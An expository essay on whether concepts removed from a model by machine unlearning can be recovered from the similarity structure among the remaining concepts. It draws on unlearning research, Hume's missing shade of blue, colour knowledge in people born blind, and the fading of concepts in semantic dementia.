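# Whether removed concepts can be recovered from the similarities among what remains

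## What it means to remove a concept from a model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most early work responded to European law, which gives people a right to demand deletion of their data. A company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply. Developers now also try to remove whole subjects, such as the Harry Potter books, an artist's style, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Concept erasure, a related line of work, alters a model's internal representations so that nobody can read a chosen attribute from them.

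A model learns its concepts together. It learns about zebras alongside horses and donkeys, by adjusting many of the same weights (the numbers that training sets). If someone then removes the concept of zebras, the way the model ranks and groups the remaining animals may still reflect what it learned about zebras. How much an outsider could learn from this depends a good deal on what "remove" means.

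### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a small image classifier labels each photograph as a zebra, horse, donkey or tiger. Its developers want to remove the zebra class and keep the other three. The zebra photographs are the forget set, and all the others are the retain set.

Most of the network's layers turn the pixels of a photograph into a list of numbers, the representation (also called the features). The last layer turns the representation into one raw score per answer, the logit. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the whole classifier as Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the representation of photograph x, W holds one row of weights for each answer, and b adds a constant to each score. A final step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities that sum to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give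 the formula as

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit for answer i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities and makes the small ones visible. The full set of probabilities for one photograph is its soft label, as opposed to the single correct answer. Here are some invented logits for a photograph of a zebra, with the probabilities that follow from them:

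| Answer | Logit | Probability | At temperature 3 | With zebra masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 9 | 93.4% | 56.6% | none |
| Horse | 6 | 4.7% | 20.8% | 70.5% |
| Donkey | 5 | 1.7% | 14.9% | 25.9% |
| Tiger | 3 | 0.2% | 7.7% | 3.5% |

Horse and tiger are both wrong answers, but horse is much less wrong. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a BMW, which a good classifier will rarely mistake for a garbage truck and even more rarely for a carrot. The model's similarity structure is this pattern of which concepts it treats as more or less alike, and it is easiest to see in how the model ranks possible answers.

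The distances between representations also hold information about a concept. The average horse photograph probably lies closer to the average zebra photograph than the average tiger photograph does, which makes horse a neighbour of zebra. An item is typical of its category if it lies close to the average member. Concepts also share weights. A weight that helps to pick out hooves serves zebra, horse and donkey, so changing it for one can affect the others. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term cross-influence for a related quantity, the amount by which the presence of one training example changes the model's chance of being right about another.

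How much structure there is to find depends on the training. Gao and colleagues base part of their analysis on neural collapse, an idealised end state that real networks only approach. In this state, every training photograph of a class maps to the class average, and all the class averages are equally far apart. Zebra would then be as far from horse as from tiger, so neither the distances nor the rankings would single out a neighbour.

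### Three standards of removal

The least demanding standard concerns only the model's answers. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) states it informally as "I do not want my model to generate content related to X". Masking is enough to meet this standard. If the zebra logit is set to minus infinity before the softmax, the model never answers "zebra", and it classifies the photograph in the table as a horse with 70.5% probability. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) raised an early concern in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that a digit recogniser that leaves out its score for "9" may still contain everything it learned about nines.

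Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, implemented this trick by freezing every layer but the last and training the last one to copy the original model's outputs with one class masked. This took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then compared the result, and those of five published unlearning methods, with a model retrained without the class. The trick came closest to the retrained model on a membership test, which tries to tell whether given data was used in training, and second closest on the similarity of outputs. Yet its representations were exactly those of the original model, because the earlier layers were frozen.

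Some published unlearning methods left information about the removed class in the model's earlier layers. Jeon and colleagues replaced each unlearned model's last layer and trained only the new layer, using 2% of the data. Several models then recognised the removed class with over 82% accuracy, while the model retrained without the class reached at most 41%.

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for one common method, which deliberately raises the model's error on the forget set. If neural collapse holds and the representations do not change, the best the method can do is flip the zebra row of W to point directly away from the average zebra and add a share of the zebra direction to every retained row, including those for horse, donkey and tiger. The model then stops answering "zebra".

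Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask for a good deal more: the weights themselves should carry no information about the removed answer. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a world where the true answer is 1949, train a model there, and apply the same unlearning procedure. If removal is complete, the weights in the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way, though they may differ through the randomness of training. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure. The condition is

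I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At zero, someone who holds the unlearned weights can guess the year no better than someone who doesn't.

This works for a fact that could easily have been otherwise, and Deeb and Roger restrict it to questions that are practically impossible to guess. It does not work for the fact that a zebra has four legs, which a model could safely guess from horses and donkeys. It would work for an arbitrary detail, such as whether a photographer took every zebra from the left or the right, if a coin toss decided it. If the side can still be recovered from the unlearned weights, they still contain information about the zebras. Deeb and Roger found that training on some removed facts brought back others, which suggests that the methods they tried mostly hide information. They also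 grant that safety may not require full removal, since information that is hard enough to reach might be acceptable, but "hard enough" is difficult to test.

The third standard compares the model with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *Revisiting the Past* again gives an informal version, in which the model behaves "as if it was never trained on X". Two training runs on the same data end in different weights, so the formal definitions compare distributions of models. One common definition compares the probability that unlearning produces weights in a given set with the probability that retraining does. For every such set, each probability must be at most e^ε times the other, plus a small allowance δ.

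Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one tests different things depending on which data the retraining left out. Suppose the training data held a thousand zebra photographs and one photographer withdraws five. A model retrained on the other 995 still recognises zebras, very likely including those in the five withdrawn photographs. An unlearned model that matches it satisfies the photographer's request but still has the concept of a zebra. Triantafillou and colleagues call this "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for cases where the reference model trained on no examples of the concept. Only a reference trained without any zebras is useful for studying whether the concept can be recovered.

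Matching that reference also limits what an attacker can learn about the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues proved a bound that holds for anything an attacker computes from the scrubbed weights. The mutual information between the result and any attribute of the forget set cannot exceed the average divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between that result and the one the attacker would get from a model trained without the forget set. If the divergence is zero, the attacker can learn nothing about the zebras from the weights beyond what the retained animals already implied. Removing the information does not guarantee a match with the reference, however. Overwriting all the weights with a constant removes all information about zebras, but the model can then no longer tell a horse from a tiger, so it is nothing like the reference.

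A reference model trained without zebras can still be surprisingly good at recognising them. Features that separate horses from tigers also help to distinguish zebras, given enough examples. Gao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a new last layer on top of frozen representations, for a CIFAR-10 model that had never trained on one of the classes. The probe recognised that class 77% of the time, against 94% for the original model. Jeon and colleagues reported only 41%, probably in large part because they allowed 2% of the data for learning, while Gao and colleagues used the full dataset.

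The two groups draw different lessons from this. Gao and colleagues try to beat the reference, and one of their variants brings the probe down to 31%. Jeon and colleagues call removing more than retraining would "over-unlearning". A result of 31% is better than 77% for making zebras hard to recognise, but it may reveal that something was removed, which is a problem if the removal is meant to go unnoticed.

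### What an adversary might want, and what it can see

An adversary could have any of four aims, and reaching one does not guarantee the others.

- Detect that something is missing. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, could tell from a language model's logits, or even its text, whether it had undergone unlearning. Accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts that had nothing to do with the removed material.
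- Identify what is missing. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested 258 models and picked out the unlearned examples with up to 99% accuracy. They stress that an adversary may manage this without being able to retrieve the content. For classifiers, *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports an attack on the weights that inferred the label of the forgotten class more than 80% of the time on every dataset.
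- Place it among other concepts. An adversary who works out that the missing animal lay close to horse and donkey, and far from tiger, has placed it, possibly without ever arriving at the word "zebra".
- Recover its content or function. For the classifier, function would mean sorting zebras correctly again. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that a little further training easily restores the original behaviour of language models that appear to have forgotten. Such relearning is evidence of leftover knowledge only if it goes faster or further than learning the same thing anew.

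Even a perfect match with the reference does not rule out recovery. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* considers an adversary who can query a language model both before and after exact retraining. The leak comes from access to both models. Using the older one to guide the newer one improved the extraction of removed data, in some cases doubling the success rate.

The adversary's access to the model matters as much as its aims. With only the top answer, the adversary sees "horse". With full probabilities, it sees 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. With the weights, it can also inspect representations and train the model further. Each level of access includes the ones below it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) counts access to probabilities as "black-box", while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI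 Audits* (2024) counts it as "grey-box", so a claim about black-box attacks may or may not assume access to probabilities. A single top answer reveals no ranking, but an adversary can work out a rough one from the top answers to a thousand zebra photographs, some "horse" and some "donkey".

### Why "horse" proves nothing

If the adversary shows the unlearned classifier a zebra and gets "horse", that answer may come entirely from what the model learned about the remaining classes. The classifier has to give one of its three answers. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) describes this standard set-up, in which the model returns a distribution over the known classes and has no answer for "none of these". A classifier trained only on horses, donkeys and tigers would have features for hooves, manes and long faces. A zebra would activate them, and "horse" would very likely be the top answer. In *Unlearning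 Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a model retrained without cars mostly labelled them as trucks. Golatkar and colleagues make the general point that some properties of the removed data can always be inferred without the model. For example, anyone can guess that a missing photograph of a face shows two eyes.

A trace is a measurable difference between a model that lost a concept and one that never had it. Suppose ten zebra-free references, trained with different random seeds, give horse a probability of 80% to 88% for the photograph in the table. The masked model's 70.5% is then a trace, even though its top answer is the same. If the references range from 65% to 75%, we can't tell from that number whether the model ever had the concept. If a developer pushed the model so far that it answered "tiger", it would stand out more than in either case.

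The reference has its own weaknesses. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different data can lead to the same weights, up to a small error, because a developer can swap the batches that contain a removed item for others that produce nearly the same update. They conclude that weights alone cannot prove removal, and that only an audit of the procedure could. Similarly, an adversary who finds that a model differs from the usual run of references has statistical evidence about its past, but not proof. Some abilities may have no reference at all. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a model could learn from almost any picture, so there is no particular set of training examples to leave out.

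*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects that the retrained model used as a reference is often unknown or impossible to audit. For a small classifier, an adversary can train a stand-in on similar data, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that a single stand-in was enough for their attack. For large language models, Deeb and Roger call it impractical to filter the training data and repeat the pretraining, so even the developer may have no reference to compare with.

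## What relations to other concepts can say about a missing one

In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume imagines a man who has seen colours of all kinds for thirty years, except for one shade of blue. The man then sees all the other shades of blue laid out from the deepest to the lightest. Hume thinks it plain that he will "perceive a blank" where the shade is missing, and will notice that the colours on either side of it differ more than any other adjacent pair. Hume expects most people to agree that the man could also imagine the missing shade.

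Hume's own theory implies that the man couldn't imagine the missing shade. Hume holds that every simple idea (one that has no parts) first comes from a matching experience. He says that nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one, and that someone born blind never has "the least traces" of ideas of colour. He also argues that each shade is a separate idea, because if neighbouring shades didn't differ, one could move step by step from a colour to its opposite without finding any difference. So if the man could imagine the missing shade, he would have a simple idea without a matching experience. Hume accepts this exception but thinks it is too unusual to justify changing the general rule.

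Some readers think Hume dismissed the missing shade too easily. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* argues that the case may well show that his empiricism rests on a mistake, which Hume denied. Williams (1992), in *Is Hume's shade of blue a red herring?*, considers a repair based on Hume's later account of "distinctions of reason". These let us separate in thought things that are never found apart, such as the colour and shape of a marble globe, by comparing the globe with other objects. Perhaps the man could separate how blue a shade is from how dark it is, and then combine a familiar blue with a new degree of darkness.

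Another response is that the man may not have the idea at all. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* imagines Blake, whose colour chart lacks blue-227. Blake could ask for something darker than blue-226 but lighter than blue-228, and mix paints until he got it. He would see the shade only once the paint was right, so his success wouldn't show that he had the idea beforehand. This seems right to the extent that Blake can notice the gap and describe what belongs there using only the order of the other shades. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether he can also picture the shade.

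The man notices the gap only because the shades form a fairly even series. If the steps between them varied a lot, one wide step wouldn't stand out. Animals don't form an even series, so a wide gap between horse and tiger wouldn't suggest that anything is missing. The man also corresponds to the retrained reference, because he has never seen the missing shade, so whatever he can work out about it is not a trace.

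### Deleting a row from a similarity table

Suppose a classifier's animals lie on a flat map, with horse at (0, 0), tiger at (4, 0), donkey at (0, 3) and zebra at (1, 1). Real representations often have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the principle. These are the squared distances:

| | Horse | Tiger | Donkey | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Tiger | 16 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
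| Donkey | 9 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Zebra | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Deleting the zebra row and column leaves three distances: 4 between horse and tiger, 3 between horse and donkey, and 5 between tiger and donkey. These would be the same if the fourth animal had been at (1, 1) or (−20, 7), or had never existed. So someone who sees only the remaining table can't tell where zebra was, or even that there was a fourth row.

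The remaining distances rule out some combinations of distances to the zebra. Horse and tiger are 4 apart, so no animal can be within 1 of both. But every point on the map satisfies such constraints, so they don't rule out any location for the zebra. They only help an adversary who already knows some of the zebra's distances.

An adversary who gets the whole deleted row back is in a much better position. (The soft labels that the original model gave for zebra photographs might be one source of it.) If zebra is at (x, y), the row gives three equations:

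x² + y² = 2

(x − 4)² + y² = 10

x² + (y − 3)² = 5

Subtracting the first from the second leaves −8x + 16 = 8, so x = 1. Subtracting the first from the third leaves −6y + 9 = 3, so y = 1. Zebra was at (1, 1). Without the donkey equation, y could have been 1 or −1. Fixing a point in d dimensions generally takes exact distances to d + 1 neighbours, which mustn't all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, such as a line in the plane.

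Inexact distances can still be useful. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) located each of 93 US cities from its distances to the others. They used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, and then fitted the map to the known coordinates of the other cities. With the true distances, the average error was 190 km, perhaps because the method flattens a curved surface. With distances guessed by a LLaMA language model, the average error was 347 km, compared with 1,440 km for random predictions.

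An adversary will often have only a ranking. Suppose it knows that zebra was closest to horse, then donkey, then tiger. The points equally far from horse and donkey form their perpendicular bisector, the line y = 1.5. Zebra was closer to horse, so it lay below this line. It was also closer to donkey than to tiger, so it lay on the donkey side of the bisector between those two, 8x − 6y = 7. These two conditions restrict zebra to a wedge with its tip at (2, 1.5). The wedge contains (1, 1), but it is unbounded and also contains points as distant as (−100, 0).

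A fourth neighbour can close off the region. If ostrich is at (−3, 0) and the adversary learns that zebra was further from ostrich than from tiger, then zebra lay to the right of the bisector between ostrich and tiger, which is x = 0.5. The remaining region is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1.5), (2, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and its area is 1.5.

Each additional neighbour adds a bisector with every existing one. A new bisector either shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged. Ten neighbours in a plane have 45 bisectors, which divide the plane into as many as 916 regions, and the ranking identifies one of them.

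More dimensions make this much harder. Enclosing a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries, and a ranking of n neighbours gives only n − 1 boundaries that don't follow from the others. So the adversary needs at least d + 2 neighbours, which is four in a plane but 770 in a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for representations. A classifier with ten classes has far too few, unless its representations vary mostly along a few directions.

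### What could make up for the deleted row

An adversary who has only the remaining distances needs more information, which regular structure among the concepts can sometimes provide. If a list of animals contains stallion and mare, ram and ewe, and bull without a partner, anyone can see what kind of word is missing and guess that it lies in roughly the same direction and at the same distance from bull as mare does from stallion. Mendeleev similarly left gaps in his periodic table and predicted the properties of the missing elements from their neighbours. A taxonomy can also reveal gaps if its branches follow a common pattern. But most sets of concepts don't have a fixed number of slots, so a classifier for horses, donkeys and tigers doesn't look incomplete without zebras.

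A second model that still has the concept could supply the missing distances if the two models arrange their concepts similarly. Roads and Love (2019) tested how well similarities alone can match up two sets of concepts in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*. They built one set from text, one from the objects that appear together in photographs, and one from the sounds that occur together in recordings. Each set gives a table of similarities. The entries in two tables should agree well when the concepts are matched correctly, dog with dog and cat with cat, and less well when one table is shuffled.

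Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy, and checked whether the more accurate mappings gave better agreement. For text and images, the correlation between accuracy and agreement depended heavily on the number of concepts:

| Concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

With few concepts, there is a good chance that some wrong mapping fits better than the right one. Adding the sounds as a third set helped, most of all with ten concepts. The fraction of wrong mappings that fitted worse than the right one rose from about 0.50 to 0.61.

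The best-fitting mapping may also match a concept to the wrong member of the right group. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the agreement by only 0.16% on average, while a swap across groups, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%. If all concepts are equally similar to one another, as they would be under complete neural collapse, every mapping fits equally well and matching is impossible.

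Roads and Love showed that the information was there, but they didn't offer a way to find the best mapping, and even ten concepts have 3.6 million possible mappings. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged each class's representations and searched for the mapping that made the distances between classes agree best. Using 33 vision models and 27 language models, they could match some sets of classes without any labelled pairs. Accuracy varied a lot with the choice of classes, so they also developed a way to pick sets that were likely to match. A leading commercial solver failed even on problems with fewer than 30 classes.

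*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matches individual images and captions. It groups each model's representations into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It then alternates between pairing up items and rotating one space onto the other. The error is the fraction of candidates that rank above the true match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, the average error was 0.154, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP, which trained on 400 million images with their captions. When both models were text models, the error was zero to four decimal places. Two models of the same kind may therefore share almost all their structure, while image and text models seem to share mainly the broad outlines.

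Matching a single pair of models is still unreliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that 68 of 105 attempts at image–text matching failed, meaning they scored above 0.05. They then combined seven sets of image representations into one space and three sets of text representations into another, which is easy because every vision model can process the same images and every language model the same texts. When they aligned the two combined spaces, none of the 105 cases failed, and the average score fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099. An adversary with several intact models could use the same method.

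An adversary who studies an unlearned classifier may not need a blind search, because the remaining classes usually keep their names. The adversary can pair horse with horse and donkey with donkey in the second model, then look up zebra there and copy its distances from the other classes. If the second model has horse and donkey 6 apart and horse and tiger 8 apart, the adversary halves all the distances and solves the equations above.

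However, this works just as well for mules, okapis and giraffes. The second model may have thousands of concepts that the classifier lacks, and the adversary can use alignment to find where a suspected concept would have been, but not whether the classifier ever had it.

Regular structure and a second model would help the adversary just as much if the classifier had never trained on zebras, so neither relies on a trace of that training. A trace can exist only if training on zebras changed how the classifier arranges the other animals and that change survived the removal. In the deleted table example, we assumed there was no such change, since the other distances were the same with or without zebra.

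Suppose instead that classifiers trained without zebras place horse and donkey between 2.4 and 2.6 apart, and the unlearned classifier places them 3 apart because fitting zebras nearby during its original training moved them. The remaining table then contains evidence about the missing row. To locate the zebra from this one odd distance, the adversary would also have to know how a new class tends to move its neighbours, which they might learn by training small classifiers with and without various classes.

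### What people born blind know about colour

Hume's claim that people born blind have no trace of colour ideas can be partly tested by experiment. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, Marmor (1978) asked 48 students to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Sixteen had been blind from birth or early infancy, 16 had gone blind later, typically at around 15, and 16 could see. Marmor used multidimensional scaling to turn each group's rankings into a map. All three maps showed a colour wheel in roughly the order of the spectrum, from red through yellow, green and blue to violet. The only reversals in the early-blind group's wheel were gold with yellow and purple with violet.

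Most of the early-blind students said they hadn't thought of a rainbow or a colour wheel while ranking. They described learning about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

The group map accounted for more than half of the variance in the rankings of every sighted student, but of only 7 of the 16 early-blind students. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, reported a weaker result: every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. More recently, *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues* tested 20 adults born blind and 15 sighted adults. Both groups found "redder" most natural for comparing two red objects, less natural for a red and a purple one, and least natural for a red and a blue one, but colour similarity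 affected the sighted group's judgements more. People seem able to learn roughly how colours relate to one another without ever seeing them, and some seem to learn this very well.

Blind people's colour associations probably come largely from indirect clues in language. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) trained word vectors on fiction and used them to predict how people rate colours on scales such as cold to hot. The predictions worked for both sighted people and people born blind, though less strongly for the latter. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the rated adjectives, then training new vectors, made almost no difference. The researchers had also collected 242 linking words by asking people questions such as what is both red and fast. Deleting every sentence that contained any of these words weakened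 the predictions sharply. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) likewise attribute the associations to indirect links, where two words appear in similar contexts but not necessarily together.

These word vectors are a kind of retrained reference, since the researchers removed the direct statements before training. The vectors still contained the relation between blue and cold, so finding such a relation in an unlearned model would be poor evidence that the removal had failed.

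### A location is not a definition

Marmor thought that the early-blind students had learned how colour names relate to one another, but not which things the names apply to. She expected that if they suddenly gained sight, they wouldn't be able to point to something red. Shepard and Cooper found something similar in people with red–green colour blindness. Their rankings of colour names gave the usual colour circle, so they knew that red and green belong far apart. But when they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the red–green direction because they couldn't see the difference.

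An adversary who recovers the zebra's location at (1, 1) knows that the missing animal was much like a horse, somewhat like a donkey and less like a tiger, but a mule might fit about as well. The adversary can't infer stripes from the location without also knowing that some direction on the map corresponds to stripiness. Arbitrary details, such as the side from which every zebra was photographed, are even harder to recover because they would affect the location only if they changed how similar the zebras looked to the other animals.

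To get from a concept's location to its content, the adversary needs a way to generate examples from that location. In their 2026 experiments, Schnaus and colleagues used an image generator trained only on photographs. They mapped captions into the space of image representations without using any image–caption pairs, then generated a picture from each resulting location. The pictures showed the right broad class and scene but often lacked finer details.

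For a removed concept, the result depends heavily on the generator's training data. A generator trained on horses but not zebras might well produce an odd-looking horse at (1, 1). One trained on zebras could add the stripes, but the adversary would then be getting them from the generator, not from the unlearned model.

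## How concepts fade in semantic dementia

The early-blind students in Marmor's experiment had never seen a colour, so they resemble a retrained reference. People with semantic dementia are more like an unlearned model. They once knew what an elephant was, and they lose that knowledge slowly enough for researchers to test what remains at different stages.

Semantic dementia is a rare brain disease that erodes people's knowledge of what words and things mean. *An update on semantic dementia* (Landin-Romero, Tan and colleagues, 2016) traces its discovery to the 1970s, when Warrington recognised that three patients who couldn't identify objects had lost this kind of knowledge. In a later series of 100 patients, the average age at the first visit was 64, and half survived for almost 13 years. The disease shrinks the front parts of both temporal lobes (the anterior temporal lobes), usually more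 on the left.

Patients go on speaking fluently and grammatically, but with less and less content. They may repeat "caterpillar" perfectly without any idea what it means. A patient asked about their comprehension might answer "What's comprehension?" (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024, *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*). Patients can still remember recent events, find their way around and solve non-verbal puzzles fairly well. But they do badly on tests of meaning that need no words, such as choosing which two pictures belong together, so they seem to have lost the concept and not just its name.

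### What goes first

Patients generally hold on longest to things they met often, typical members of a category, and broad distinctions such as the one between animals and plants. Typical things tend to be familiar, so it is hard to tell which property protects them. To separate the two, Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, used 16 sets of three items that people had rated as equally familiar but not equally typical of their category. They tested 15 patients with semantic dementia, though not every patient did every task, and 12 healthy people of similar age.

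Healthy people named atypical items more accurately than typical ones, while the patients did better with typical ones. Many of the patients' wrong answers were too general, such as "dog" for a Dalmatian, and they often gave no answer.

In another task, the patients sorted pictures of animals into land, water and air creatures, and sorted plants and manmade objects similarly. They got 91% right for items of high or medium typicality and 64% for atypical ones. Healthy people got 98% of the atypical ones right. These figures leave out six animals, such as penguins, that healthy people didn't agree on. Familiarity made no difference to sorting, although it mattered a lot for naming. Rogers and colleagues had predicted this because familiarity makes it easier to tell a dog from wolves and foxes, but even an unfamiliar four-legged animal is very different from a bird or a fish.

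How much a patient seems to know depends on the alternatives in the test. When patients had to find the cheetah among seven photographs, the task was hardest if the other six showed similar cats and easiest if they showed no animals. Tests of unlearned models probably have the same weakness. A model that can no longer distinguish zebras from horses may still distinguish them from trucks, so a test with only trucks as alternatives would overstate how much of the zebra concept remains, and one with only horses would understate it.

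The loss of specific knowledge shows clearly in a patient whom Hodges, Graham and Patterson tested four times over a year and a half. As Anand and colleagues recount, the patient called a picture of an elephant "elephant", then "horse" twice, and finally "animal". The patient called a chicken "chicken" twice, then "bird", then "animal". "Horse" is wrong, but it is a much better answer than "chicken" would have been, because a horse is also a large four-legged animal. Horses are also more familiar than elephants.

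### Four-legged ducks

A drawing shows more of what a patient still knows than a single name does. Anand and colleagues collected drawings from 19 patients, 12 seen at their clinic between 2012 and 2019 and seven in the 1990s. The patients heard the name of an animal or object and drew it. Most earlier studies had asked patients to copy a picture, either directly or from memory a few seconds later, so they could partly rely on having just seen it.

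One patient first drew a duck with a beak, two legs and perhaps a hint of wings. A year later and from then on, the patient's ducks had four legs and a squarish body. Another patient drew a horse and a cat over two years. At first the horse had a mane, upright ears and a bushy tail. After one year the mane was gone and the tail was a single line, and after two years the tail and upright ears were gone too. By then the horse and the cat faced the same way and stood on four straight legs. The horse still had a longer neck and longer legs than the cat, which fits the researchers' impression that patients remember an animal's size for a relatively long time.

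Anand and colleagues use the term "intrusion" for features that turn up where they don't belong. The duck's extra legs presumably come from dogs, cats and other common animals. One drawing of a cat had a human smile. One patient drew an aeroplane with four wings that looked just like the legs on the same patient's tiger.

The intrusion of false features makes a faded concept harder to reconstruct than the loss of features alone. If features only disappeared, an observer could trust whatever was left in the drawing. But someone who had never seen a duck couldn't tell which parts of a drawing of a four-legged duck were wrong.

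Distinctive features aren't always lost first. A third patient drew a cat, an elephant and a duck with two legs each and much the same head and body, but the elephant still had its trunk. A single detail like that is enough to identify the animal, even if almost everything else is lost.

The study's main evidence is qualitative. Each patient started with common animals and moved on to rarer ones until they repeatedly said they didn't know what the animal was, so different patients drew different animals. Only three patients made drawings at three different times. The researchers also scored the drawings in an exploratory analysis, but they acknowledge that such scores are partly subjective and that the sample was small. The drawings are good evidence that concepts can fade gradually, but they don't show how often patients draw ducks with extra legs or how long they usually keep drawing an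 elephant's trunk.

### Why stripes go before legs

Rogers and colleagues explain the order of loss with neural networks in which every concept is a pattern of activity over the same units, and similar concepts have similar patterns. Damage distorts these patterns. On the flat map of animals, horse was at (0, 0) and zebra at (1, 1). Suppose a photograph of a zebra now produces a pattern at (0.4, 0.4). Its squared distance is 0.32 from horse and 0.72 from zebra, so the network will probably output "horse" and omit the stripes. The output will still correctly include four legs and hooves, because horses have those too.

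The network can retrieve the stripes only if it produces a pattern quite close to the original one for zebra, but it can retrieve the four legs from a pattern anywhere among the mammals. The same explanation works for the duck. If its pattern drifts away from the birds and towards the many familiar mammals, a drawing based on it will have four legs.

The effects of typicality and familiarity are also consistent with this account. An atypical animal lies near the edge of its category, so a small shift can move it into another. Rogers and colleagues give the example of jellyfish, which resemble plants more than most sea creatures do because they have no eyes, fins or tails. Familiar concepts have more robust patterns that lie further from those of their neighbours, so it takes more damage to confuse them.

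Where the brain keeps these patterns is more controversial. Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph (2014), in *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, defend a "hub-and-spoke" model. In this model, separate regions of the brain (the spokes) deal with what things look like, what they sound like and how people handle them, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes combines all this into one representation. The hub lets people recognise that apples and bananas are similar despite their different shapes, colours and textures. When it is damaged, people rely on superficial features, so a patient may deny that an emu is a bird but accept that a butterfly is one.

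Hoffman and colleagues tested whether patients could still combine features when they learned something new. Seven patients and 12 healthy people learned to sort abstract designs into two categories, A and B. Three features mattered: the shape of the figures, how many there were, and the colour of the background. Each feature usually, but not always, indicated the category. Both groups averaged 67% correct, but the patients relied on individual features and didn't combine them. If the exceptions were spread evenly, using just one feature would give the right answer for 14 of the 18 training designs. Two people (or two models) can therefore be equally accurate even if they have learned very different things.

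On the rival view, a concept is made up of the regions that store its different features, connected directly to one another rather than through a central hub. Hoffman and colleagues object that damage would then have to be spread over much of the brain to impair every kind of concept across all the senses, whereas in semantic dementia fairly localised damage does so.

Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues (2023), in *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model*, argue that earlier computer simulations supported the hub model less than they seemed to. In those simulations, researchers placed word meanings in the part of the network representing the anterior temporal lobes, damaged the network, and concluded from the degraded activity there that meanings had been lost. Shtyrov and colleagues call this reasoning somewhat circular. They modelled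 12 brain areas, reserved none of them for meaning, and had the network learn by strengthening connections between cells that were active together. Damage to its anterior temporal area reduced word comprehension but left repetition fairly intact, as in patients. Meanings in this network were spread over several areas, some of which served as connecting hubs, so the result counts against a single store of meaning in the temporal lobes more than against hubs in general.

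The order of loss doesn't depend much on who is right about this, because on either view many concepts share the same cells and connections, and a distorted pattern is more likely to preserve what a concept has in common with its neighbours than what distinguishes it from them.

### When lion and tiger grow closer

If concepts lose their distinctive features first, neighbouring concepts should become more alike for a while. Some of the best evidence for this comes from priming experiments, in which a person typically sees a word and then decides whether a string of letters is a real word. People recognise "tiger" faster after "lion" than after an unrelated word, and the time they save is the priming effect. Some patients save more time than healthy people do, even when they respond much more slowly overall. Researchers call this hyperpriming.

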